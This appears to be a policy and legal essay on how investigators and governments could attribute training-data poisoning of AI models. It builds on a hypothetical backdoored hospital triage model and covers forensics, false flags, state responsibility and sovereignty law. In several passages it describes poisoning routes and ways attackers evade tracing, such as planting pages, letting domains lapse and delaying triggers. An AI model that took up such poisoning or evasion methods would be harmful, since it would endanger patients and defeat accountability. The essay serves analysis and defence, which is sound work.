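Investigators have much more evidence to work with in an ordinary break-in than in a poisoning attack. *Attributing Cyber Attacks* (Rid and Buchanan 2014) lists the usual clues: malicious code, the servers that control it, the intruder's movements inside the network, working hours, language, and mistakes. The 2014 US indictment of five Chinese military officers noted that their control servers were inactive at lunchtime, overnight and at weekends, Shanghai time. Researchers concluded that Stuxnet, which sabotaged Iranian centrifuges, and a spying tool called Duqu had the same developers, because the two programs shared code that hardly anyone else had.

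Poisoning by intrusion leaves the same kinds of traces, and a well-run developer will also have a log of who changed which training file and when. Banerjee and Aarne recommend tamper-proof logs, which matter here because an intruder who can edit the data may be able to edit the log too. An insider is easier to identify once someone suspects a file, because the log links the change to a staff account. But changing training files may be that person's job, so the log alone won't show malice.

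Poisoning by publication may leave no evidence except a web page. There is no malware to analyze, and the operator never has to connect to the victim's network. If the page was on Wikipedia or GitHub, the site will have a dated history of changes under an account name. If it was on the operator's own site, investigators can look at domain registrations, hosting accounts and designs that several sites share. VIGINUM used clues of this sort to connect the Pravda network to TigerWeb, but the Pravda sites were still online when it investigated. Someone planting a backdoor needs only a few hundred pages and could take them down once crawlers have copied them.

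Delay makes an attack harder to trace. In the hospital case, the operator might publish the pages in one year, the developer might train on them the next, and the doctors might notice the pattern the year after that. By then the domains may have lapsed and the hosting companies may have deleted their records. An attacker can also create the delay deliberately. Hershkovitz warns that an adversary could plant a backdoor well in advance and trigger it in a crisis, when investigators would have the least time.

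Poisoning by supply leaves longer-lasting evidence. Investigators can examine the corrupted dataset or model itself, and the site that hosted it will usually have a record of the upload date and account. If the attacker started from a public model, investigators can compare the two files to see which parameters changed. However, anyone can open an account under a false name, and people constantly adapt and re-upload one another's models. The person who uploaded a poisoned checkpoint of the kind that Minnich and colleagues warn about may not know it is poisoned.

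Tracing is easier when developers know who contributed what. In federated learning, several organisations train a shared model without pooling their data. For example, each hospital trains on its own patient records and sends only the resulting changes to the model. *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning* (Jia, Fang and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for working back from a misclassified input to the participants who caused the error. This immediately gives investigators an organisation to examine, although someone else may have hacked its systems.

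How easily investigators can trace a backdoor also depends on what it does. A backdoor like Hu and colleagues', which runs the attacker's program, would give investigators that program to analyse and a server to trace, much as in other intrusions. The backdoor in the hospital's model gives bad advice without contacting whoever planted it, and that person may never touch the system again. For the same reason, a slant in an intelligence agency's model would probably be harder to trace than a backdoor that stole the agency's files.

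If the 30 health-advice sites share a template and a hosting account, one operator probably ran them all. But low-budget health sites copy one another's articles, so some of the 400 pages may have come from people who had no part in the plan. If activists had been circulating similar text, as Poison Fountain does, investigators would also have to consider whether several operators who had never met published the pages independently.

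### From an operator to a government

Rid and Buchanan give an example of how investigators connect an operator to an organisation. In 2014 a researcher at the security company CrowdStrike was following an intruder who used the handle "cpyy". Registration data connected the handle to a real name, and the name led to blogs and an online photo album. Pictures in a folder called "office" showed military hats and a recognisable building in Shanghai, which proved to be the headquarters of a Chinese army unit. Since an army unit is part of the state, identifying it also largely established the link to the government.

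Whoever registered the 30 health sites might be as careless. Rid and Buchanan found that most of the convincing public evidence in the cases they studied came from an operator's mistake. They argue that investigators need only one mistake, so intruders have to avoid them every time. That argument is weaker when an attacker poisons data by publishing web pages, because someone who puts up 400 pages and leaves has fewer chances to make a mistake than a spy who keeps returning to a network for two years. The attacker's working hours are also less useful as evidence, because software can publish pages at any time of day.

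The evidence may also point to the wrong organisation. A freelancer may have several clients, and an employee may do private jobs from the office. Some security companies already doubted the value of research into individuals in 2014, and Rid and Buchanan accept that a personal link alone may not be enough. In the hospital case, an old invoice might connect the hosting account to a man who works at a marketing firm in the suspected country, but he may have been working for the firm or for himself.

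The remaining question is whether a government directed the firm. *Honing Cyber Attribution*, a paper on state-directed intrusions, notes that states can hide their role by delegating the work to non-state agents. It proposes assessing how inclined a state is to delegate, and using that to correct false positives from more technical methods. This could be a useful check on hasty accusations, but a state's general habits are weak evidence about a particular job. Investigators have been stuck on this question with TigerWeb, whose client, if it has one, is still unknown.

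Closing that gap requires intelligence gathering. The FBI began with a forensic investigation of Moonlight Maze, a long series of intrusions into US government networks that came to light in 1998. The Defense Department then added intercepted communications, human sources and old overhead images of suspected buildings, to see whether anyone had recently installed communications equipment. Investigators needed this additional evidence to attribute the intrusions to the Russian government with reasonable certainty. In the hospital case, the equivalent would be a payment from a ministry, a message ordering the work, or a source inside the firm. The training data can't provide such evidence, which is why Rid and Buchanan think that states with strong intelligence agencies will always be better at attribution than private companies.

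Because the target is a military clinic, investigators may already suspect a particular country and be tempted to attribute the attack based on motive. Rid and Buchanan warn against this with their own hypothetical case, in which Saudi officials find that a few Saudi Shia activists carried out a cyberattack on the national oil company, and assume without good evidence that Iran ordered it.

### False flags

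An operator may also frame somebody else. Rid and Buchanan note that working hours and language settings are easy to fake, though investigators rely on both. A poisoner who buys an expired domain also takes over its history, so a hurried investigator might blame the previous owner. An outsider who got poisoned text into one of the social media accounts that the Pravda sites copy could have that notorious network republish it. The network would then really have published the poison, but without knowing what it was.

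Shan and colleagues warn that an attacker could craft a misclassification so that their traceback tool blames an innocent supplier of data. They think this would be difficult, since the attacker would need access to the training data, but they left the question for future work. They also advise having a person confirm the result before anyone takes lasting action. Gao and colleagues assume that users report dangerous code honestly, and exclude false-flag reports. That assumption is sensible for a developer cleaning up a dataset, but risky when two governments are already hostile and a third party might gain from a quarrel between them.

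The best protection against a false flag is to use sources that one forger could not easily control all at once. Investigators who are fooled by the web pages may still detect the forgery in the hosting payments, and very few forgers could also fake the private messages of another country's officials. This protects governments with good intelligence much better than a hospital or an AI company.

### How sure could anyone be?

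The invented probabilities below illustrate how the doubts compound in the hospital case. Each one applies only if the findings above it are correct.

| Finding | Probability | Running total | Evidence that would help most |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model underrates the clinic's patients by design | 0.95 | 0.95 | More paired tests, and a check of the clinic's past referrals |
| The 400 web pages caused it | 0.8 | 0.76 | The complete training data, and retraining without the pages |
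| One operator planted the pages | 0.7 | 0.53 | Provenance records |
| The operator was working for the marketing firm | 0.6 | 0.32 | Payments, messages and personal links |
| A foreign government directed the firm | 0.6 | 0.19 | Intelligence |

Each finding is more likely than not, but confidence in the whole account is only about 0.19. The remaining 0.81 includes possibilities in which the government is still responsible. It might have planted different pages from the ones the investigators found, or hired the man directly rather than through his firm.

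The table also gives some idea of what better records could achieve. Data provenance records, which show where data came from and who changed it, would help most with the question of who planted the pages. Raising the probability for that question from 0.7 to 0.95 would increase the total to 0.26. Good records should also establish exactly what the model trained on, and raising the second probability to 0.95 as well would bring the total to 0.31. But even if investigators were certain of everything down to the operator, the total would be only 0.36, because web records cannot show who gave the orders. With the original web evidence and intelligence good enough to raise the last two probabilities to 0.95, the total would be 0.48. Combining that intelligence with the better records would bring it to 0.77.

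The value of provenance depends on records that are hard to forge. Shan and colleagues say that a model's owner must be confident that the information attached to training data is accurate and tamper-resistant, and they describe this as an open problem. A dated record that a page came from a certain domain is still useful, but it does not identify the person who posted the content.

Rid and Buchanan would object to the table, because they argue that no technical routine can calculate attribution and that mathematical formality can conceal a lack of insight. They are right that nobody could justify choosing 0.6 over 0.5 for a marketing firm they had only just heard of. Investigations also do not always follow the table's sequence. Before anyone had found a poisoned page, an intercepted order from a ministry could show that a government had set out to poison the model, though not that the poisoning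 had worked. The arithmetic still helps guard against the common error of assuming that a conclusion is plausible because each step towards it is.

They argue more broadly that attribution is a matter of degree. Investigators can be nearly certain how an attack worked, fairly sure who carried it out, and unsure who ordered it, so it is usually a mistake to ask whether a case is solved or unsolved. They add that governments decide for themselves when the evidence is good enough to act on, and that they put more effort into investigating more damaging attacks. Much of the useful work on the hospital case could proceed without settling how much proof states should demand before accusing one another. At 0.76, the supplier could already withdraw the model and warn other developers, including those in the country it suspects, about the 400 pages.

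## Who could name a culprit and be believed?

The hospital's supplier can withdraw a poisoned model without convincing anyone, but a government that blames another state for the poisoning will achieve little unless it convinces other governments. What it has to prove depends on the kind of claim it makes.

Technical attribution means finding which data, accounts, machines and operators caused an incident. Political attribution is a government's decision to name another state as responsible. Legal attribution means showing that the conduct counts as a state's own under the law of state responsibility.

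A security company can identify an operator without saying whether a government was involved, and a government can accuse a rival based on intelligence it never publishes. In *The Attribution of Cyber Operations to States in International Law*, Chen, Coco and colleagues (2025), two Chinese and two European lawyers, stress that political attribution alone cannot justify countermeasures, the otherwise unlawful acts that a wronged state may take to make the wrongdoer stop. The accuser also needs legal attribution.

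### When a contractor's work counts as the state's

The legal tests come from the Articles on State Responsibility, which the International Law Commission, a UN body of lawyers, completed in 2001. Courts and governments treat the Articles' rules on attribution as binding custom, although the Articles are not a treaty.

Article 4 covers state organs. If a military unit runs the websites, publishing their content is the state's conduct, even if an officer acting in an official capacity exceeded orders. A private firm can count as an organ only if it depends completely on the state and has no real autonomy. Article 5 covers bodies that a state's law empowers to exercise governmental authority, such as a security company that runs national cyber defences. A firm that runs content sites would probably fail this test, because anyone can publish articles without governmental authority.

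For most contractors, the relevant rule is Article 8, which covers private actors who act on a state's instructions or under its direction or control. Instructions need not be detailed, but anything the firm does beyond them is the firm's own act. Direction suggests a continuing relationship in which the state guides the work without giving explicit orders.

Courts disagree about how much control makes a state responsible for what others do. The International Court of Justice requires "effective control", meaning that the state controlled the particular operation from start to finish and could have stopped it. The tribunal for the former Yugoslavia accepted "overall control", where a state supports an organised armed group and helps to plan its activities in general. Some scholars want to use this looser test for cyber operations, but Chen and colleagues think it is too early to call that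 the law. The test also requires an organised armed group, so it would not cover a web-design company.

They also give an example of effective control that resembles poisoning by supply. A state secretly hires a software company to hide malicious code in a widely used program, oversees the work and makes sure the program reaches the intended targets. The state would presumably also have effective control if the product were a free coding model.

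For a contractor that publishes poisoned pages, the tests would work out roughly like this:

| What the accuser can prove | Is the poisoning the state's act? |
|---|---|
| A ministry ordered pages that would turn medical models against one clinic | Yes, because the firm followed instructions |
| A ministry approved every batch of pages and could stop publication | Probably, through effective control |
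| A ministry ordered flattering articles, and the firm added the poison on its own initiative | No, because the firm went beyond its instructions |
| A ministry paid the firm, suggested targets and welcomed the results | No, because money, suggestions and approval are not enough |
| The firm acted alone, but the president later adopted the operation as the state's own | Yes, under Article 11 |

The third case would cause the most trouble, because a firm hired to flood the web with favorable articles has the same invoices and ministry contacts as one hired to plant a backdoor. Even after tracing the money to the ministry, an investigator would still need to find out what the ministry had asked for.

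A ministry could not necessarily escape responsibility by staying ignorant of the details. *Attribution*, a survey of national views by CCDCOE, the NATO-affiliated cyber defence centre in Estonia, reproduces Germany's published position that a state must control an operation to be responsible for it but does not need detailed insight into its technical side. On that view, a ministry that ordered a firm to corrupt a rival's medical AI would be responsible even if it did not know about the trigger.

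TigerWeb, the company behind the Pravda network, would not meet the Article 8 test on the public evidence, since nobody has identified a client, let alone a client's instructions. The EU could sanction it anyway. Germany says explicitly that putting a person or company on the EU's cyber sanctions list does not amount to legal attribution to a state.

### How much proof an accuser owes

UN texts call for care in making accusations but don't specify how much evidence is enough. Under norm (b) of the eleven voluntary norms of 2015, states should consider "all relevant information" about an incident, including its wider context, the difficulty of attribution and the extent of the consequences. In 2021 a UN group of governmental experts added that a victim should look at the incident's technical features, its scale and impact, and the results of any consultations with the other state. The group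 also repeated that accusations "should be substantiated" and that an attack's origin in a country's territory or infrastructure may not be enough to blame its government. Finding that a country's data centre hosted the poisoned pages would therefore do little to prove that its government was responsible.

Banks (2019), in *The Bumpy Road to a Meaningful International Law of Cyber Attribution*, complains that the 2015 text does not indicate which evidence counts. At least eleven states, including the United States, Britain, France and Germany, have said that international law does not require an accuser to publish evidence. Russia has argued that states should not assign blame publicly without supplying technical evidence.

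Most lawyers favour requiring stronger proof for a stronger response. In *Non-Escalatory Attribution of International Cyber Incidents*, a paper from the UN's disarmament research institute, Kastelic (2022) would accept a fairly lenient standard for merely unfriendly acts and a very high one for self-defence. The highest confidence reached in the hospital case, an invented 0.77, might justify protesting or expelling a diplomat, but it would fall well short of the "fully conclusive" evidence that the International Court of Justice requires for the gravest charges.

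Chen and colleagues disagreed about evidence that a state obtains illegally. The Chinese lawyers argued that it should not support a public accusation and that a response based on it would be unlawful. The Europeans thought a state could rely on such evidence if its conclusion was correct, but would have to answer separately for how it got the material. This matters for poisoning because a spy agency may well have hacked the other country's networks to get the intelligence connecting a contractor to a government. Under the Chinese lawyers' rule, an accuser might have to discard its best evidence.

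### What happens when governments accuse one another

In February 2018 Britain, the United States and several allies blamed Russia's military for NotPetya, destructive malware that had spread from Ukraine to companies around the world the previous summer. They published very little evidence, and the Kremlin called the charge groundless. US prosecutors gave details in October 2020, when they indicted six officers of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service. Chatham House, a British think tank, notes in a 2026 study of Russia's cyber proxies that the indictment identified the hacking group Sandworm as part of the GRU. Since the GRU is a state organ, that would settle attribution under Article 4, but the indictment came more than three years after the attack.

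The SolarWinds case is a closer parallel to poisoning by supply, because customers installed the corrupted product themselves. Intruders had hidden malicious code in updates to a network-management program. On 15 April 2021 the United States blamed Russia's foreign intelligence service, imposed sanctions and expelled ten diplomats. Britain's Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office also publicly accused Russia that day. Russia denied involvement and expelled ten Americans.

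Governments had become much better organised by July 2026. In *Cyber / Russia*, a statement issued on 13 July by its diplomatic service, the EEAS, the EU accused Centre 16 of Russia's Federal Security Service (FSB) of controlling several hacking groups, including Turla. The statement listed nine countries among the targets and described sabotage of heating and power plants in Poland. Britain joined the EU in blaming Centre 16 for an attack on Polish energy infrastructure in December 2025. According to Willkie (2026), a law firm's summary, British officials said the attack had failed but could have cut off electricity to 500,000 people in winter. NATO's *Statement of condemnation by the North Atlantic Council* (2026) backed the accusers, as its 2025 statement of the same title had when Estonia, France, Britain and the United States blamed the GRU for other attacks.

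France published the most detail. The French Foreign Ministry's *Statement of attribution to Russia of malicious cyber activities targeting France* (2026) named the FSB's Unit 61240 as responsible and gave dates for intrusions into defence ministry email accounts, the embassy in Moscow, a server in the judicial sector and a research institute that works for the defence industry. French cyber and intelligence agencies released a joint technical report the same day.

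Sanctions and diplomatic protests followed. ComplexDiscovery, a trade site, counted 13 new EU sanctions listings and 24 British ones. *Nato fordømmer russiske dataangrep*, a news report in Norway's Teknisk Ukeblad, says that Germany, France and Finland decided to summon Russia's ambassadors. The Kremlin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, replied that such accusations never came with evidence, according to the Russian government's newspaper, *Rossiyskaya Gazeta* (2026). The newspaper added that President Putin had mocked European claims in June for resting on the words "highly likely". Russia's mission to the EU told RIA Novosti, a state news agency, that Moscow was ready to investigate incidents professionally with the EU, but that the EU preferred to make accusations in public.

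Peskov's complaint fit the French case poorly, because the accuser had just published a technical report. But a reader outside the alliance could reasonably ask how many of the 27 EU members had checked the evidence themselves. Kastelic points out that coalition members differ in their ability to verify a claim, so a joint accusation rests partly on trust. The other 26 governments may have signed because they believed one member's intelligence agency.

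The accusers also avoided committing themselves on the law. The EU said that some of the criminals, activists and companies involved were acting under Russia's "instructions, direction or control", the wording of Article 8, but did not say which ones. According to Chatham House, no state has yet explicitly tied a public attribution to a breach of international law. Some states lack the evidence, some fear retaliation, and others want to keep the rules vague because they run their own cyber operations.

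Western governments have also blamed Russia for websites and media outlets that use no malware. Germany has attributed information manipulation by the media platform RED to Russia, according to an earlier EEAS statement. Ten of Britain's July 2026 listings concerned Rybar, a media company that Britain accuses of spreading falsehoods and interfering in elections. Governments can therefore make a political attribution for a content site even when there is no break-in to investigate. But in those cases the harm consisted of articles that anyone could read. To accuse a site of poisoning a model, a government would also have to show what happened inside the model.

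### China's accusations

China makes similar accusations against the United States. In October 2025 its Ministry of State Security said it had solid evidence that the US National Security Agency had attacked the National Time Service Center, which maintains China's standard time. The foreign ministry raised the case again in August 2026, after the US Justice Department and FBI seized web domains belonging to two hacking platforms. The US agencies said a Chinese state-sponsored group called QTFY had created and run the platforms. *US statement lacks factual evidence and turns facts on their head* (Global Times, 2026), from the Chinese state-run newspaper, takes its title from foreign ministry spokesperson Lin Jian's response. Lin described the attack on the time centre as preparation for large-scale sabotage and, according to *China rejects US cyber smear* (Feng, 2026), complained that the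 United States had never responded to the charge.

Either government would probably give a similar answer to an accusation of training-data poisoning. China could support such an accusation with good technical evidence by pointing to the text a prankster put on GitHub, which weakened the safeguards of DeepSeek's R1 model. A Chinese ministry could prove every technical step of how that happened and still be wrong to blame Washington.

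### An independent investigator

One response to this stand-off is to have someone other than the accuser examine the evidence. In 2016 Microsoft proposed a forum in which experts from governments, companies, universities and civil society would investigate major attacks and publish what they found. RAND's *Stateless Attribution* (2017) went further and proposed excluding governments from membership, so that none could steer the findings.

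According to Kastelic, these and later proposals call for a body that would collect and assess technical evidence, submit its work to peer review and explain its methods. It would help on request when a victim lacked the skills to investigate or the accused disputed a finding. It would not rule on whether anyone had broken international law, and states would keep the right to make their own accusations. Countries without strong cyber agencies would benefit most. Pakistan has called for a common approach to attribution under the UN, while Japan has expressed reservations about a new international mechanism.

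The usual precedent for such investigations is the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), whose inspectors can collect samples and have separate laboratories test them. Training data suits this procedure better than soil in one respect, because investigators can copy it perfectly. Laboratories in Brazil, China and Germany could each train a small model with and without the suspect pages and compare results. But identifying sarin also narrows the list of suspects, because few groups besides governments can make and deliver much of it. Anyone can publish 400 web pages, so the tests would be far less help in finding out who ordered the poisoning.

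Governments would also hesitate to give the body secret evidence, since that could expose a source. Supporters can reply that the body's job would end with the technical findings, and that governments could then add their intelligence to facts that everyone could check. This arrangement would make an accusation harder to dismiss entirely, but sceptics would still have to take the last and most disputed step on trust.

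Vetoes are a problem if the body reports to the UN Security Council. In 2022 the United States proposed a resolution on North Korea that drew on the work of a UN panel of experts to describe hacking by the Lazarus Group. Chatham House reports that it had strong support, but China and Russia vetoed it. A joint team from the UN and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) could name those responsible for chemical attacks in Syria, but it closed in 2017 after Russia vetoed its renewal. The following year OPCW members, who have no veto, voted by a large majority to let the organisation's own staff identify the perpetrators.

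That avoided the veto but didn't produce agreement. Kastelic notes that some states have called OPCW investigations opaque or biased, and their findings "unreliable and technically unconvincing". A cyber body would attract the same charges. RAND's exclusion of governments would offer little protection, because many of the companies with the best forensic skills are American and some sell their services to the US government. Mixed panels that published their methods and allowed dissent would be more credible. Chen and colleagues offer a modest example, since they agreed on most of the law and recorded where they differed.

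A permanent body with the power to name states looks unlikely while the major powers distrust one another this much. A network of laboratories that could repeat one another's tests on suspected poison seems more achievable, because governments would have to give up much less.

### The developer holds the evidence

Any such laboratory would first need the training data. France could examine its own ministries' servers before it accused the FSB, but in a poisoning case the victim and holder of the evidence is usually a private developer rather than the government. Developers have several reasons to keep their records to themselves.

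How a developer chooses and mixes its data is a valuable trade secret. Details of its filters would help a competitor, and the next attacker even more. A list of sources could also lead to copyright claims. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors over pirated copies of their books, so a developer's lawyers will be reluctant to give a foreign investigator a full inventory. Customers might also sue if the records showed that the company had ignored a warning.

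The developer's own account is not neutral evidence either, because a developer would find it less embarrassing to be the victim of a foreign intelligence service than of a careless contractor. If an American company supplied the only evidence for an American accusation against China, other governments would have good reason to want an independent assessment.

Investigators could reduce the problem by sending the developer digital fingerprints of the 400 suspect pages (short codes computed from the text) and asking which ones appear in its training set. The reply would reveal almost nothing about the rest of the data. But developers clean and reformat the text they collect, which changes an exact fingerprint, so the search would have to allow for near matches. Investigators would also have to rely on the developer to answer honestly, unless an outsider could watch or run the search.

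Leading developers have recently given outsiders internal access for other purposes. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) describes giving six staff of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, access similar to an employee's. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. These organisations publish independently within an agreed scope, although OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

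So companies can let outsiders see sensitive work without publishing it. But these evaluations are only partly comparable to a poisoning investigation. Anthropic and OpenAI chose these evaluators and agreed to the terms voluntarily, and the evaluators assess the companies' AI systems and the risks they pose rather than provide evidence in a dispute between governments. Letting a company redact trade secrets is reasonable in a safety report, but in a poisoning investigation the redacted passage might be the one that showed the developer's own mistake.

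A review for that purpose would need stricter terms. The reviewers could work on the developer's premises, confirm whether the pages were in the training set, and supervise the training of the two comparison models. They would publish their findings and how confident they were in them, but keep the rest of the data confidential. The developer would have to preserve its records once anyone raised a suspicion. Governments might also have to protect the reviewers' notes by law, since authors and publishers could otherwise try to obtain them through the courts.

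The choice of reviewers would matter as much as their access. An American developer would be very unlikely to admit an expert nominated by Beijing, and Beijing would not accept a panel of the developer's usual evaluators. Both might tolerate reviewers from a country such as Switzerland or Singapore. The accused government would probably reject their findings anyway, but governments in neither camp would have better evidence than one side's word.

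## Does international law already forbid it?

A legal case against a state for poisoning training data must show both that the operation was the state's own act and that it broke an international obligation. No treaty mentions training-data poisoning, so the case would have to rest on general rules of international law. Many governments would regard poisoning by intrusion as unlawful under those rules, although Britain and the United States have avoided the legal position that would make this easiest to argue. Poisoning by publication is probably lawful in most cases, unless it does grave physical harm or coerces a government.

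### Force and coercion

Article 2(4) of the UN Charter bans the threat or use of force between states. Whether an operation counts as force depends mainly on how severe its effects are, so it matters little how the poison is delivered. In *Lieber Studies Big Data Volume*, a 2024 essay on the military-law blog Articles of War, the American law professors Gary Corn and Eric Talbot Jensen argue that data poisoning is unlikely to reach the threshold. Many lawyers think the Stuxnet sabotage did reach it, but Corn and Jensen note that no state has said so.

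The hospital case would be harder to dismiss. If the poisoned model sent heart-attack patients to the back of the queue and a dozen of them died, their government could argue that the poison had the same effect as a small bomb might have had. It would still have to show that the poison, rather than an overworked doctor, caused the deaths. An untriggered backdoor has injured no one, so it would not count as force on any usual reading. Nor would it justify self-defence, which requires an armed attack that is under way or imminent.

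The ban on intervention applies to less violent acts. An act violates it if it is coercive and concerns matters that international law leaves each state to decide for itself, such as its elections or foreign policy. Corn and Jensen judge whether poisoning is coercive by its intended result, not by the kind of data or the corruption itself. They would probably find coercion if the poisoner meant to dictate another state's actions or deprive it of a protected power. They add that there is very little state practice to guide this judgment.

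Suppose a rival slants a foreign ministry's model so that it gives softer advice on a border dispute. The officials may be misled, but they still make the decision, and nobody has pressured them. It would be coercion if the rival instead planted a backdoor in the tax agency's model and threatened to activate it unless the government dropped a tariff. Kurosaki (2026) holds in *The AI Sovereignty Paradox* that secretly manipulating training data does not deprive a state of its freedom to choose its policies. That seems right for the slanted advice but too broad as a general rule. A trigger that made an electoral office reject thousands of valid registrations in the week of a vote would take away some of the state's control over its own election, even without a threat or demand.

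The ban on intervention could cover all three routes because it does not require a break-in. But few poisoning operations would be coercive enough to violate it, so most of the legal argument is about sovereignty.

### Three positions on sovereignty

Sovereignty is a state's exclusive authority over its own territory, including the computers there. Governments disagree about whether a cyber operation can violate sovereignty without amounting to force or intervention. Kurosaki, a Japanese professor of international law who has advised his government, sorts them into three camps.

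France and the African Union hold that any unauthorised access by one state to another's systems violates that state's sovereignty, even if it does no damage. The African Union's common position represents 55 states, most of which have been targets of hacking far more often than they have hacked others. Austria's 2024 position extends the idea to industrial espionage. Kurosaki asks why, if breaking into a chip manufacturer violates sovereignty, breaking into a system used to train AI would not.

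Most Western governments, and Japan, hold that a remote cyber operation violates sovereignty only if it has certain effects. Their main reference is the Tallinn Manual 2.0, a study of how existing law applies to cyber operations. CCDCOE's *Scenario 05*, a worked legal example from the centre that hosted the manual's drafting, lists the effects that count under the manual: physical damage or injury, systems that stop working, or interference with inherently governmental functions such as elections. The manual's experts could not agree on how badly a system must fail. Some suggested that having to reinstall the operating system would be enough.

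Britain does not accept that sovereignty is a separate rule, and relies on the ban on intervention instead. The United States has said only that a cyber operation may violate international law "in certain circumstances", and has not committed itself on sovereignty. Kurosaki attributes both positions to the two countries' own espionage, since a rule against unauthorised access would make much of what Britain's GCHQ and the US National Security Agency do in foreign networks unlawful.

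Whether a dormant backdoor violates sovereignty depends on which view a state takes. A foreign intelligence service might break into a British developer's network, add a few hundred poisoned examples to its fine-tuning data and leave. On the French view, it would violate sovereignty as soon as it got in. Under the Tallinn tests, no violation would be visible at first, because the model would work normally and pass its evaluations. The victim could argue that a backdoored model is impaired from the start, but Kurosaki objects that nobody can demonstrate the impairment until it shows itself, perhaps years later. Proving that the poison interfered with a governmental function would require tracing cause and effect over the same period. On the British view, the break-in would violate no rule of sovereignty, no matter when the damage appeared.

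Kurosaki slightly overstates the problem of proof. A scan or an informer might reveal a backdoor before anyone uses it, and the developer might then have to withdraw the model and retrain it. If reinstalling an operating system can count as a loss of functionality, retraining a large model is surely a stronger case. But a state that never finds the backdoor still has no grounds for complaint under the Tallinn tests.

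The manual's experts agreed that a state organ violates sovereignty if it conducts a cyber operation while physically present in the target country, although a few made an exception for espionage. An intelligence officer who takes a job at a data contractor there and corrupts its files on site would therefore probably breach sovereignty at once, but, oddly, a colleague who made the same edit from abroad might not.

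Some governments now want protection against intrusions they have carefully avoided calling unlawful, which is the paradox in Kurosaki's title. In 2023 Britain hosted a trial in which British, American and Australian drones shared data and engineers retrained the drones' AI models in flight. If an adversary had broken in and poisoned that data, Britain would have had no clear basis for calling the intrusion a violation of its sovereignty. The United States has a similar problem with Pax Silica, an initiative it leads, whose 24 signatories have committed to protecting sensitive technology from "undue access, influence, or control". Kurosaki argues only that the United States cannot keep putting off the choice, not that it must adopt the French view.

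Kurosaki also thinks that customary law is moving toward the French and African position. It may be, but the new rule is not yet established. Custom develops from what states consistently do in the belief that the law requires it, and states routinely break into one another's networks. Kurosaki answers this objection with the International Court of Justice's Nicaragua judgment, under which a state that breaks a rule and denies it leaves the rule intact, while claiming a right to break it would weaken the rule. China denied stealing the personnel records of more than 21 million people from the US government, and Russia denied the SolarWinds intrusion. But spy agencies deny lawful operations too, so a denial is poor evidence of what a government thinks the law is. A former director of the CIA and NSA even called the theft of the personnel records "honorable espionage work", which does not sound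 like an accusation that China broke the law.

### Poison that needs no break-in

Even if every government adopted the African Union's position, a rule about access would leave out much of the problem. In Kurosaki's own example of practical poisoning, the attacker buys expired domains for 60 dollars and never enters anybody's system.

| What the state's agent does | If any unauthorised access is a breach | If only certain effects are a breach |
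|---|---|---|
| Hacks a developer from abroad and alters its data | Breach on entry | Breach only if the required effects follow |
| Takes a job at a developer and alters its data on the premises | Probably a breach, though the agent has a valid password | Probably a breach, because the agent is in the country |
| Posts poisoned pages on the agent's own website | No breach | Breach only if the required effects follow |
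| Uploads a backdoored model for others to download | No breach at first, but a breach if the backdoor later lets the agent into a user's system | Breach only if the required effects follow |

The Tallinn tests could therefore be stricter on poisoned web pages than a rule based only on access. A state that crippled a foreign air-traffic model by publishing web pages might well have violated sovereignty on the German view. France's 2019 policy paper objects not only to access but also to effects that another state produces on French territory by digital means. Read literally, that would cover poisoned pages that changed a French model, but also much ordinary foreign broadcasting. Any ban on poisoning by publication faces a similar difficulty, because publishing a web page is normally lawful and poisoned pages may look like any others.

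A victim might have a stronger claim against the country the poisoned data came from. In the Corfu Channel case of 1949, which arose after mines in Albanian waters damaged two British warships, the International Court of Justice held that a state must not knowingly let others use its territory for acts contrary to other states' rights. Governments disagree about how far this duty binds them in cyberspace, and the UN's cyber norms include it only as a voluntary commitment.

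Such a claim would avoid the hardest part of attribution, because it does not require proof that the host country's government ordered anything. The victim has to show that the government knew about harmful activity on its territory and failed to take reasonable steps against it. In the hospital case, a diplomatic note listing the 30 web addresses would be strong evidence that the government knew.

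But the duty has the same gap as the rules behind it. It concerns acts that violate another state's rights, and if a government could lawfully publish the pages itself, it is hard to see why it must stop a private group from doing so. The duty should be most useful against break-ins launched from rented servers. For poisoned pages, it would help mainly after serious harm had occurred. *From Non-Intervention to Positive Obligations* (Bayer, 2025) discusses a related difficulty in foreign political interference, where powerful private actors may do the damage while international law concentrates on the conduct of states.

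### Does silence mean permission?

Corn and Jensen argue from these gaps that poisoning could be lawful. Their example is an American operation to slow China's AI development by corrupting its training data. China's research is not an armed attack on the United States and would rarely be an unlawful intervention, so the United States could not justify the operation as self-defence or as a countermeasure. The operation would have to be lawful in its own right. Corn and Jensen think it could be, because they find no rule against cyber sabotage as such, just as they find none against espionage. A carefully designed operation might stay below the threshold of force and avoid coercion, and they conclude that international law would not prevent an operation that did both. They say they are not recommending such an operation.

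The argument is strong against anyone who assumes that such a hostile act must be illegal, but it is weaker on sovereignty. The essay analyzes only force and intervention, although the longer chapter it is based on also reviews sovereignty, according to the abstract on the law blog barnoldlaw (2023). If the American agents had to hack a Chinese company to reach its data, France and the African Union would consider the operation unlawful from the start. Publishing the poisoned data instead would avoid that objection, but it would be much harder to avoid harming everyone else who trains on the same pages. Any legal argument that permits the United States to poison Chinese data would also permit China to do the same to American data.

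Samuel White, a researcher at the National University of Singapore, thinks it is wrong to treat such conduct as legally neutral. In Articles of War's *Year Ahead 2026* (2026), he cites the Martens Clause, which dates from the Hague peace conference of 1899. Under the clause, people not protected by a specific treaty rule on war remain protected by the principles of humanity and the dictates of public conscience. White suggests that the clause might apply before a war begins, when most poisoning would take place, because its wording refers to cases that existing rules do not cover. He would then ask whether the harm was foreseeable, whether civilians depend on the affected system, and whether anyone could control or reverse the damage.

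The hospital attack would fail all three tests. Anybody who teaches a medical model to underrate emergencies can foresee deaths, patients depend on the system, and removing the poison may require retraining. A backdoor that only made a military drone misidentify a rival's tanks would do much better on these tests, at least if the poison stayed in military data. White doubts that the poison would often stay there, because civilian and military developers share and reuse datasets.

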